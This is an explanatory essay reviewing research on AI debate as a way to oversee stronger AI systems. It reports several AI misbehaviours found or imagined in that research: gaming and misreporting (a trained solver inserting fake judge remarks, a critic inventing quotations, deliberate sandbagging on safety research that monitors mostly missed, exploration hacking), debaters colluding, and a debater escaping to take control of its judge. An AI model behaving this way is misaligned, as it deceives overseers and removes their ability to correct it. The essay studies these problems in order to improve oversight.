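These results depended heavily on the judge being unable to read the story and on the quotations being genuine. A debater could leave out an awkward passage but not invent one, and the other side could quote the missing passage to a judge who could trust the quotation. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the story too. This suggests that part of the gain came from finding evidence for the judge rather than from helping the judge check an argument.

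A person supervising a very capable AI system, by contrast, may have all of the code or the whole proof in front of them and still not understand it. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a situation closer to this in 2024, using weak AI judges on mathematics, coding and logic. Debate's gains over consultancy were smaller on these tasks, and it did not consistently do better than having the judge answer alone.

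### People who already have an opinion

Most judges already have opinions on public questions, whereas they have none about a story they have never read. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose COVID-19, a subject on which opinions are strong. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about it and 34 sceptics, and asked them whether specific claims were true. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. Someone who believes that masks work could easily reject this claim wrongly.

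Each judge gave an answer, then spent about 11 minutes with either two copies of GPT-4o arguing opposite sides (a debate) or one copy arguing for a randomly chosen answer (a consultancy). The models could cite reference sources, and the judges could question the models. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancies.

Almost all of the difference among mainstream judges came from the answers that debate did not spoil. The percentages that Rahman and colleagues report work out to these numbers of sessions:

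| Mainstream judges | Debate | Single consultant |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 232 | 227 |
| Wrong at first, right afterwards | 36 | 35 |
| Right at first, wrong afterwards | 20 | 52 |

The consultant corrected as many mistakes as the debate did, but it also talked people out of far more right answers. When a mainstream judge began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, the judge stayed right only 39.5% of the time. This fits the experiments on one-sided persuasion, in which people moved towards whichever side the AI argued for.

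Sceptical judges' accuracy rose from 62.0% to 69.0% after debates and from 59.3% to 64.3% after consultancies, and the difference between the two formats was not statistically significant. It isn't clear why a single consultant helped the sceptics but made the other judges less accurate. All 896 sessions came from 68 people, so the evidence is weaker than the number of sessions suggests.

Judges' confidence was more accurate after debates than after consultancies, in which they talked to a single consultant. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's stated probability of being right and the outcome, counted as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Lower scores are better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Always saying 50% would have scored 0.25, which is better than judges did after consultancies.

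The 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, in which debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, handled prior beliefs more carefully. For each of ten subjects, the researchers wrote one true and one false general view, and pairs of specific statements that would seem natural to somebody holding each view. For example, a person who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will probably also think that American policy in the 1970s was about exploratory research, when it actually limited an existing market. Each person answered a specific question, read one debate about it and answered again.

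Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each other. Each made three contributions of up to 100 words, and both wrote at the same time, so neither had the last word. Carro and colleagues required each debater to stick to the general view behind its statement, because otherwise the two might have drifted into saying the same thing in different words.

I find the result encouraging but weaker than it looks. Judging from the percentages, about 92 people judged debates and 80 heard a consultant. With groups that small, the nine-point gap in final accuracy could easily be due to chance. The better evidence is that the same people became more accurate after reading a debate. But they started below 50%, so their accuracy would have risen even if the debate had left them only guessing. With so few people, their final accuracy is also not clearly better than guessing.

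Carro and colleagues had another group read a debate and then answer a question about a different part of the same subject, to check whether people had changed their general view or only learned one fact. This group was right 58.4% of the time, almost the same as the first group and again not significantly better than chance.

Here too, confident judges were right more often. Those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75.0% of the time, compared with 61.3% for all judges who had read debates, a sample that included some who went on to discuss the question in groups. A developer could therefore act only on the confident verdicts, but that would mean discarding 72% of all verdicts, and a quarter of the remaining ones would still be wrong. People who were less sure beforehand seemed to gain a little more from debate, but the difference could be due to chance.

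Combined verdicts were more accurate than individual ones. When Carro and colleagues pooled the verdicts of small groups and gave confident judges more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% afterwards. Group discussion did not improve accuracy further.

### When the judge is another AI system

Training a large model takes far more verdicts than people can supply, so the judge will usually be an AI system. Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to several. These are the results for judges that had no instructions about what to believe:

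| Judge | Right before the debate (%) | Right afterwards (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 | 90.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

Only the improvement for GPT-5.2 and the decline for Gemma, a very small model, were statistically significant. Most of the larger models had little room to improve, since the facts were probably in their training data. This makes the experiment a poor test of whether a judge can learn something new from a debate, but it does show that a debate can make a judge less accurate. Half of each debate argues for something false, and hearing that half can only reduce the accuracy of a judge that already knows the answer.

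To imitate people with mistaken beliefs, Carro and colleagues also told some models to hold a false general view. With such a view, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% afterwards. With a true view, its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4%. So the debate seems to have pushed it further towards what it already believed, perhaps because it could find support for either view in the transcript. A single consultant had the opposite effect, raising its accuracy when its view was false and lowering it when its view was true. Debate helped Gemini 2.5 Pro when it began with a false view, raising its accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2%.

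The researchers admit that these instructions were a little contradictory, since the judge was supposed to answer from its assigned point of view but also change its mind if it heard good enough reasons. Some of the results may reflect how each model follows instructions rather than what persuades it.

Panels of AI judges still reached wrong answers, and seven judges did no better than three. When seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, judges in the minority changed their answer 16.5% of the time if they were right and 8.6% if they were wrong, so discussion favoured the wrong answer. In panels that mixed models and personas, judges in the minority changed their answer 11.1% of the time if they were right and 27.8% if they were wrong, and discussion improved accuracy.

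### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues studied why debate helps some AI judges and not others. They used programming problems and visual logic puzzles, and hid nothing from the judge. A strong model proposed a solution, a second copy of that model said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model decided whether the solution was right. They compared this with a version of consultancy in which the proposer argued for its own solution without a critic.

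The judges were scored with macro-F1, which averages separate scores for recognising right and wrong solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. Adding a critic raised macro-F1 by 14 to 16 percentage points in three of the five pairs of models, though one of those gains was only 7 points with a simpler prompt. In the other two pairs, the critic made no real difference.

In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the two failures, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking of its own once the critic had spoken, merely reporting that the critic disagreed. With only five pairs, these conditions are a plausible guess rather than a rule, but a developer could test for both before relying on a critic.

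Debate could help a judge that was bad at solving the problems itself. In one of the pairs where debate helped, the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, could solve only 12.5% of the logic puzzles alone, while the model it was judging, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 62.5%. A critic could point to a place where the solution contradicted one of the puzzle's examples, and the judge could check this without solving the puzzle.

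In the successful pairs, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. For training, this is more useful than rejecting fewer right solutions, because rewarding a model for bad work teaches it to do more of it, while failing to reward good work slows its learning a bit.

Elasky and Nakasako, two of the same researchers, had earlier got mostly bad results from a different set-up, in which both participants chose their own positions. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. When both participants were wrong, the judge tended to endorse a plausible-sounding argument, and reading the debate strengthened this tendency.

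A reader of *When does debate help a weak judge*, a later post on the successful experiments, objected that the experiments weren't really adversarial, since the critic was free to agree. The researchers accepted this. Their results therefore show that an independent second opinion can help a weak judge, but not that a judge can cope with a debater who is trying to mislead it. The post also explains that good tests have become hard to find, because models had already solved nearly everything in several problem sets and the answer keys for others contained too many mistakes.

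*Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* (Yudelson, Oza and colleagues, 2026) found that debate had little or no benefit over a lone judge when reviewing research code for sabotage.

### As the debaters pull ahead

If debate works only when the judge is nearly as capable as the debaters, it won't be much use for supervising systems far more capable than we are. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure the effect of this gap in ability using Elo ratings, which come from chess. A player rated 400 points above another should win about ten games for every one they lose. Engels and colleagues gave each model one rating for general ability and others for its skill as a debater and as a judge.

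More capable models were better judges on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to attract popular misconceptions, but they were not better at defeating the judge when they debated. This is less surprising given that a stronger debater also faces a stronger opponent. Results were similar on two other sets of questions, and on a fourth, capability made little difference to how well models judged or debated.

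They also calculated the chance of success for a chain of supervision, in which a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which oversees a still stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so two steps with a 72% chance each would give about 52% for the chain. For debate, with an overall gap of 400 points in general ability, the best chain had a 51.7% chance of success, and the chance was lower for stronger systems.

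I would not want to rely on a safety method that fails almost half the time, though the exact figure is not very reliable. It comes from straight lines fitted to the results of a few dozen models at most, all now old and none trained for debate. Engels and colleagues also assumed that the two debaters would oppose each other rather than cooperate to deceive the judge.

People may be an exception to the idea that debate works badly when there is a wide gap in ability between judge and debaters. Carro and colleagues' human judges presumably knew less than any of the large models, yet they gained more from debate than most of those models did. The researchers suggest that debate helps most when the gap is moderate, because a judge close to the debaters' level has little to learn and one far below it can't evaluate what they say. That would fit Gemma's collapse, but people and small language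 models differ in many ways besides ability, so this explanation remains a guess.

### Do longer debates help?

In the theory of debate, a long debate is valuable because each round narrows the dispute. Most experiments stop after two or three rounds, and the later rounds seem to add little. Elasky and colleagues found that removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference and that a single critique gave most of the benefit. This agrees with the earlier finding that judges did nearly as well when neither debater could see the other's arguments.

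Extra rounds can help a weak judge. In their 2026 study of training on mathematics problems, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words, which left it unable to solve the problems itself. This judge gave better verdicts when the solver could reply to the critic than when it saw only a critique, and the solver became nearly as accurate as one trained with the stronger judge and a critique. With the stronger judge, the reply made no difference.

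In the debates, the critic invented quotations, falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question, and wrote in capitals. The solver did much the same in its reply and accused the critic of misconduct. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics after hearing from both.

Letting a model reply to critiques can also lead a judge to accept a wrong answer. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, had models write 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, then used a weak judge's preferences to pick among them. Allowing replies raised accuracy on programming problems and visual puzzles, but on proofs written in Lean it lowered accuracy and made the judge side with the solver more often.

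We can learn little from these experiments about the long debates described in the theory. The debaters argued about a whole answer for a few turns, without splitting it into smaller claims as people tried to do in the 2019 trials. Arcadia Alignment says it is particularly interested in testing rules for splitting answers this way next.

### What happens when debaters train to win

A debater that is prompted, but not trained, to persuade a judge hasn't had thousands of chances to learn what misleads that judge. Training provides those chances, which might make debaters better at exposing mistakes or only better at fooling the judge.

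The early evidence was mildly positive. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, debaters who could read a story hidden from the judge practised against copies of themselves, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Training consultants to be persuasive had no such benefit.

Kenton and colleagues ran the most informative test so far. Neither the judge nor the model being trained saw the answer key, so the researchers could use it as an independent check. The solver trained without a critic soon learned tricks such as inserting fake remarks from the judge, which appeared in about 90% of its answers by 30% of the way through training. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

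The solver trained against a critic did not pick up these habits, although it still took shortcuts. At its best, it gave the right answer 74.7% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the solver trained without a critic. A solver trained on the true answers reached 77.3%. As training continued, the solver with a critic stayed near its best, while the one without got worse. This stability matters more than the two-point difference in their best scores, because a developer who doesn't have the true answers can't tell when to stop training.

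The researchers also told some solvers to give wrong answers. One revealed this by writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". With training, the solvers soon stopped following the instruction, because they could win more easily by solving the problem than by defending a mistake. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that a model that had learned to deceive would be a harder case than one following a prompt.

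### Does better arguing favour the truth?

Kenton and colleagues' solver became more accurate, but their critic did not become more honest. The critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely conceded anything, because it earned a reward only when the judge rejected the solution. It had learned to point out steps the solver had skipped, but also to quibble about the wording of the question. Demski's worry that a losing debater has no reason to concede seems to have been justified. Kenton and colleagues also discuss a parallel study in which critics learned to win with spurious objections, but the solver's accuracy still rose.

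A dishonest critic can help train an honest solver. One possible reason is that a right answer is easier to defend on average, even when the critic attacks everything, so the solver still gets more reward for being right. But if the critic gets good enough to win every time, the solver's reward no longer depends on its answer, and it learns nothing. This nearly happened before the researchers limited the length of critiques.

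They also tried rewarding the critic for the truth. In one version, the critic only had to say whether a solution was correct, and it learned to do this accurately. In another, it had to convince the judge of the correct verdict, and it improved very slowly. The model could recognise mistakes but struggled to convince the judge of them, perhaps because the judge was hard to sway or its verdicts were too erratic to learn from. This weakens the hope that a debater who knows the truth will find a way to show it. Khan and colleagues' more persuasive debaters had done better when arguing for true answers, but they could support those answers with genuine quotations.

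It's also unclear how much the critic's own training matters. In preliminary experiments by Kenton and colleagues, critics that did not learn gave results no better than having no critic. In Arcadia Alignment's experiments, however, adding an ordinary prompted critic fixed the loss of accuracy caused by choosing programming solutions because the weak judge liked them. Choosing the most effective critiques as well gave no clear further gain.

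The difference may be due to how strongly the solver was optimized. Picking the best of 20 attempts is fairly weak optimization, whereas a long training run gives the solver time to find whatever a fixed critic always misses. Arcadia Alignment suggests something similar, but its results come from only 28 problems.

### Checking the critic

A critic can invent mistakes, so its criticisms also need checking. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao and colleagues (2025) built a second critic to check the criticisms made by a verifier, a language model that reads a mathematical proof, lists its faults and scores it 0, 0.5 or 1. At first they rewarded the verifier for matching human experts' scores, so it could earn the reward by giving a bad proof the low score it deserved, even if the faults it listed weren't there.

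Shao and colleagues trained another model to check whether the faults reported by their proof verifier were real and justified its score, and they made this model's ratings part of the verifier's reward. By those ratings, the average quality of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. They then used the verifier to train a model that writes proofs, which solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

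This setup addresses the fault in Kenton and colleagues' critic, which faced no penalty for a bad objection as long as the judge believed it. It differs from debate in that nobody has to defend a false proof and the models don't compete for a judge's vote. It depended on experts who could grade both the proofs and the objections to them. On a question that no expert can answer, the model that checks the critic would have no reliable grades to train on.

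## What else must hold before debate can be relied on to oversee a stronger system?

Besides debate rules that favour honest answers, a developer needs to show that a particular AI system trained under those rules won't do serious harm once deployed. One way to show this is with a safety case, which sets out step by step, with evidence for each step, why people can safely use a system for a particular purpose.

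In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving of the UK government's AI Security Institute imagine an AI company that uses a system somewhat more capable than its staff to do AI research. One copy answers the developers' questions but can't run code. Another spends perhaps 12 hours in an offline data centre on work that would take people a week or two, then sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. The main danger is that the system sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results.

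The company would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game well.
2. A system that plays well gives correct answers, except in a small fraction of cases.
3. That fraction stays small while the system is at work.
4. The setting can tolerate that many mistakes.

A system that could counter every argument would most directly threaten claim 2, because if a debater can win with falsehoods, good play no longer implies correct answers. If claims 1 and 3 still held, that would make matters worse, since the company would have trained a system to deceive skillfully and maintained that skill. Claim 4 depends on the kind of work the system does, but assessing it also requires an error rate derived from the other three claims.

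### How many mistakes are too many?

Buhl and colleagues cautiously assume that every mistake is as harmful as the system could make it, and ask how many bad actions successful sabotage would take. Suppose it would take 50, and the system takes 1,000 actions in each run with an error rate of 1%. The system will make about ten mistakes per run and, if they are independent, will practically never make 50. If five were enough for sabotage, it would make at least that many in about 97% of runs.

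But a scheming agent might not scatter its mistakes at random. An average of 1% over 100 runs could also mean 99 perfect runs and one in which all 1,000 actions were bad. This is one reason to reset the data centre, since a reset makes it harder for the agent to coordinate across runs.

The company would also keep training the system while it worked. Every answer and action would be debated, and the developers would update the system at regular intervals. If one action can do at most £1,000 of damage and an update follows every 100 actions, the system can do at most £100,000 of damage before the next update. But if a single action could cause a catastrophe, no update schedule would be fast enough. The plan therefore covers only low-stakes work, where a few bad decisions can't do much harm.

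*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises research on AI alignment safety cases for departing from practice in safety-critical industries, which use safety cases to manage hazards throughout a system's life. That criticism seems less damaging to a plan that includes continual checking, but the checking helps only if the debates give the right verdicts. Buhl and colleagues concede that their argument "is not strong with current techniques".

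### Training has to find the honest strategy

Honesty can be the best strategy in a game even if no system ever learns it. Under the October 2026 rules, honesty is best for each debater whatever the other does, but training can reward only the strategies a debater tries.

Suppose Bob could refute a false argument that Alice often uses, but never does. The refutation never earns a reward, so training never makes it more likely. Alice keeps winning, both debaters' scores level off, and training appears to have finished. Bob may not have found the refutation, or he may be deliberately avoiding it so that training won't make him use it more often. Researchers call this deliberate avoidance exploration hacking.

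A developer would therefore need evidence that the debaters aren't passing up large rewards. Buhl and colleagues call this an exploration guarantee, and nobody yet knows how to get a robust one. One of their ideas is to freeze Alice and continue training Bob against her. If Bob then wins much more often, Alice had been relying on arguments he could have beaten. If her score stays about the same, that is some evidence that she had already found a strong strategy. But the test could mislead if Bob keeps avoiding his best replies.

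Another idea is to give a trusted model many attempts at each reply and keep the best, to estimate how much a debater could gain by trying more things. Buhl and colleagues strongly expect that developers will also need new ways to look inside the model. They still think an exploration guarantee is a better target than proof that a system isn't scheming. Whether a debater could have scored much higher is a fairly precise question, while scheming has no agreed definition.

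Even a system that holds nothing back may not learn the honest strategy in a realistic amount of time. Computers can efficiently solve games in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds, if the games are small enough to write out in a table. Buhl and colleagues treat this as evidence that training could succeed, but only weak evidence, because no table could hold every possible debate. A system may also know something from experience that would take an enormous argument to justify. Irving's requirements for prover-estimator debate include that Alice, one of the debaters, must know how to answer the claims correctly.

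### The opponent has to try

A judge who hears no objection has to decide whether the opponent found nothing wrong or didn't look very hard, and the silence is the same either way. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a piece of research has a serious flaw, and the opponent reports 80% of such flaws and never invents one. If the opponent says nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to about 8%. If the opponent is holding back and reports only 20% of flaws, the chance falls only to about 26%.

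A developer could measure the critic's effort by planting known flaws, but a critic that detected the test might work harder on those flaws than on real ones.

There is some evidence that a model can hold back without saying so. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI tested its model GPT-6 Astra on matched coding tasks. The model completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was framed as safety research and about 16% when it was framed as capabilities research. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the difference, which seemed connected to the model's ethical doubts about the work. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

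These tasks weren't debates, and a debater is rewarded for exposing flaws, which should encourage effort. But the gap grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI did not find the exact cause, so a developer can't assume that rewards will remove such behaviour. Safety research is also the work Buhl and colleagues would most like their system to do.

Two copies of one model might also decline to compete. Rohin Shah raised this worry in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), a written discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute. A clever system might notice that it was playing against itself and let its opponent's lies pass. If both copies did this, each would win about half its debates, the same as if both had tried their hardest. Shah wasn't sure the worry made sense. Training does give each copy a reason to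 break such a truce, since exposing a lie wins the debate, but training can reward this only if a copy tries it.

### The judge's mistakes must not all point the same way

Training can still work if the judge makes many random mistakes. If the judge gets a random 10% of small claims wrong, the honest debater still wins most of the time, so over many debates training still favours honesty. Systematic mistakes are much worse because debaters can learn to exploit them. If the judge always trusts a result that comes with an impressive graph, debaters will learn to include one whether or not the result is right.

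Buhl and colleagues would hold several debates about each research paper and use it only if it passed them all. This doesn't help if the paper has a flaw that the judge never recognises, because the paper will pass every time. If the results were independent, a false paper with a 20% chance of passing each debate would pass five in a row about once in 3,000 attempts, while a sound paper with a 95% chance each time would pass all five 77% of the time.

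Better debate rules can't correct such a judge either, because debate only reduces the work of reaching the verdict that people would reach if they checked everything.

Some false claims might survive even that complete check, even if the judges assess every small claim correctly. An argument can use a word in different senses in different parts, as in the dispute over the iceberg, and if each judge sees only one part, nobody may notice. Cross-examination can catch this trick, but prover-estimator debate can't. Buhl and colleagues hope that somebody will find a way to combine the two.

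For most training debates, the judge would be an AI model imitating people, so the developer has to worry about both the people's biases and how accurately the model imitates them. The model might also deliberately misrepresent human judgment to help the system in training. Buhl and colleagues suggest testing whether the model is capable of such deception, but this test will offer no reassurance once judge models are clearly capable of it.

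In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested how well models judge research by giving them 92 pairs of safety research proposals. The best model agreed with experts about which proposal was better 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. That is only about nine more pairs than the model would have gotten by guessing. In a rerun that November, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

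This doesn't show that the same models would be bad judges of a debate. They compared whole proposals, whereas a debate is supposed to leave the judge with a much smaller question, such as whether an experiment had a control group. But the quality of a research plan may not reduce to questions like that. Buhl and colleagues say that people may be unable to defend research taste by step-by-step argument.

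Hilton and Irving, in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, discuss rule changes that might partly protect against a biased judge. One possibility in the safety case sketch is to let debaters block questions they expect people to be biased about. This could help an honest debater avoid a trap, but a dishonest one could block the question that would expose a lie, so somebody would have to decide which blocks were justified.

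### Could a debate show that a perpetual motion machine won't work?

In an online exchange with Shah, a critic of debate described a judge who lacks the concepts needed to follow the argument. In the critic's example, an inventor shows your boss a large box that supposedly produces electricity forever. You say that perpetual motion machines are impossible, but your boss has never heard of the idea. The inventor plugs a device into the box, and the device works. He then points out that the sun has given out energy for as long as anyone can remember. Your boss finds this very convincing, and you can't rebut the sun example by waiting for the sun to burn out.

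Shah replied that you could at least point out that the demonstration proves too little. A box that produces some electricity need not produce it for ever. You could also split your case into smaller claims:

- Energy can change form, but nothing can create or destroy it.
- Electricity is a form of energy.
- The box has no infinite source of energy.
- If all three are true, the box can't produce electricity for ever.

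The inventor has to dispute at least one of these. If he disputes the first, you can split it again into claims about how often people have tested the principle and what the tests found. Eventually the boss might only have to decide whether a particular experiment has a particular result. The boss never needs to understand why perpetual motion is impossible, because debate is only meant to give the judge a correct verdict.

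If both debaters are AI systems, they should also know the same things. The honest debater then knows how the inventor's trick works and can explain it. It can also question a copy of its opponent in another context, where the copy might agree that such machines are impossible. Shah accepted that this won't help with obfuscated arguments, where both debaters know from theory that the box can't work but neither can find the mistake in the inventor's argument. He also did not try to cover the case of an inventor who sincerely believes in the box. Debate can at best bring out what the AI believes, which may be wrong.

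The critic didn't think experiments would help the boss much. Without ideas such as potential energy and entropy, a person would have to test every possible kind of machine separately. If the boss asks what energy is and can't understand any answer, you could appeal to the scientific consensus, but an AI system that knows more than any scientist will have no consensus to appeal to.

Shah did not expect the gap to be so wide. He thought a judge with unlimited time and explanation could understand the debaters' concepts, and he wanted developers to keep each system only slightly ahead of its judge. The critic answered that gaps this wide already exist between people. Shah thought arguments between people were a poor guide because they are much shorter and usually aim to make the other side understand.

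The list of claims makes debate look better than the critic allowed, because the boss doesn't have to understand all the physics at once. But the boss still needs to understand the concepts in each claim. A boss who can't tell energy from electricity can't judge the second claim, and accepting it on trust would mean no longer checking the argument.

Another participant suggested narrowing the gap by adding noise to a strong model to weaken it by any chosen amount. Developers could then create as many intermediate judges as they needed. The critic doubted this would work, because a model's behaviour may change abruptly even when its ability changes smoothly. A longer chain also has more places to fail, as Engels and colleagues found when they calculated the odds for chains of supervision.

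### Two systems that accuse each other

Yudkowsky and Shah discussed debates on questions far more dangerous than one about a box of electricity. Shah described a training scheme that starts with debates about mathematics and factual questions, then moves on to questions such as whether a minimum wage is a good idea. It would end with questions about how to carry out a pivotal act, meaning something drastic enough to stop anyone from destroying the world with AI.

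Yudkowsky asked what an answer at that stage would look like, and suggested it might tell people to email a string of genetic code to a laboratory and mix the proteins that come back by courier. He then granted, for the sake of argument, that the two AI systems don't cooperate, and asked "Now what?" if each tells its human that the other's plan is murderous.

A person can't settle this by reading the genetic code, and trying both plans would be a very bad idea. Shah's answer was that if the honesty learned in the easy debates carried over perfectly, there should be a large tree of arguments that justifies the good plan in terms people can understand. The judge would need to follow only one branch. The judge could then tell apart two accusations that sound alike at the start, because only the honest accuser can defend the smaller claims. This is a good answer if such a tree exists and the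 honest debater can find the relevant arguments in it.

Yudkowsky replied that he "flatly" disbelieved the whole scheme, partly because he thought some other kind of AI would end the world before systems trained on text learned to do original science and engineering. This forecast now looks too pessimistic about what such systems could learn, given that AI systems have since proved VP ≠ VNP. He had allowed that fairly small changes to the design might make a difference, but expected any system that could do such powerful work to be dangerous for the same reasons as the others.

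Yudkowsky's deeper objection is about what training produces. A person solving a scientific problem pursues a goal by forming hypotheses, looking for where they fail and adjusting them. Yudkowsky expected a system capable of the same work to contain a similar process. Such a system might have long-term goals of its own and perform well whenever training could change it, because that was the best way to protect those goals. It would then win its debates honestly only until it had a better way to serve those goals.

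People also have to train a system on tasks where its mistakes aren't fatal and they can grade the results. Yudkowsky expected its abilities to carry over from those tasks to dangerous ones, but not its willingness to accept correction. Shah saw no particular reason to expect the result to be safe, but no overwhelming reason to expect it to be unsafe. He agreed that a guarantee of safety would need a solution to each problem Yudkowsky raised, but disagreed that everybody would almost certainly die without one.

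Yudkowsky compared this attitude to the optimism of people building their first rocket. The forces in a rocket are large compared with the strength of its materials, so it tends to explode unless every part of the design prevents it. Engineers can learn from rockets that blow up, but he thought that nobody would be able to learn from the first uncontrollable superintelligence, and that failures with weaker systems may show only that the problem is hard. Shah thought work with weaker systems would teach people more than that.

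A reader of the discussion added that a debater determined to win might find it easier to break out of its computer and take control of the judge than to argue. Shah, who was defending debate, said he had been imagining debaters who try to win roughly as people do, by thinking about what to say. Even in that scenario, he claimed only that debate might work, putting the chance of disaster at perhaps 30% and calling his estimate very unstable.

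The safety case sketch answers some of Yudkowsky's worries by limiting what the system can do. Continual training is meant to deal with a system that behaves well only while training can change it, and keeping the data centre offline limits the damage from whatever training misses. But the sketch covers only low-stakes work, so it gives no reason to trust a debate about a plan for transforming the world.

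Institutions matter even if the debate rules are good, because somebody has to follow them. Buhl and colleagues say that a company should ideally provide evidence that it will follow its own procedure, for example by committing to regular outside checks. In an August 2026 debate with Irving on scalable oversight, Yudkowsky said he expected superalignment, the alignment of systems far more capable than people, to be beyond current human institutions or anything close to them, and Irving signalled strong disagreement (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*).

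### How long does debate have to work?

Shah and Yudkowsky disagreed more about whether debate could be useful at first than about whether it would eventually fail. Shah argued that many methods raise the level of intelligence at which the alignment problem becomes fatal, even though they don't solve it. If debate keeps systems honest until they are capable enough to help with alignment research, there may be better methods for overseeing later systems.

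Yudkowsky rejected this in MIRI's discussion. He thought an AI system that could make a real difference to alignment research would already be dangerous, whatever method it used, and that asking for a safe one was like asking for water that isn't wet. Shah gave examples of more modest help. An AI system could label the parts of a neural network in words people understand, rewrite the network as readable code, or search for inputs that make another system behave badly. Yudkowsky expected such tools to provide stronger evidence that a system was planning to kill us, but no way to make it stop. Shah pointed out that developers could train the system on the inputs that made it behave badly, though he knew Yudkowsky would regard this as one more trick.

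Buhl and colleagues agree with Shah that a temporary method is valuable. Their sketch covers a system that is only slightly superhuman, and they hope that early systems in carefully restricted settings could do essential alignment research. But the restriction may not hold once the research leaves the data centre. A false paper about how to align the next model could do more harm than one about a coding tool, because it could affect everything that model does. Buhl and colleagues also worry that statements that are misleading but not strictly false could pass every debate and cause harm over a long period.

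The time available may be short. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano, who helped to propose debate in 2018, gives a one in three chance that within a year there could be a superintelligence able to overthrow the government. He expects better methods of grading AI systems to help for the next few generations of models. But he doesn't give any current approach alone more than a 50% chance of keeping a superintelligence under human control, and the hope is that AI systems will work out the rest. On that timetable, debate would only have to work for a limited time, but people would be relying on it to oversee systems that were improving very quickly as they did the remaining research.

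A temporary method is also dangerous if nobody can tell when it has stopped working. For this reason, another critic of debate argued that researchers should study when such schemes fail rather than design more of them. Physicists know roughly where Newton's physics starts to fail as speeds approach the speed of light, but nobody has a similar account of where human judgment fails. Developers can check a judge's verdicts in mathematics against machine-checked proofs, but Buhl and colleagues warn that a judge who is reliable there may not be reliable on questions that nobody can check.
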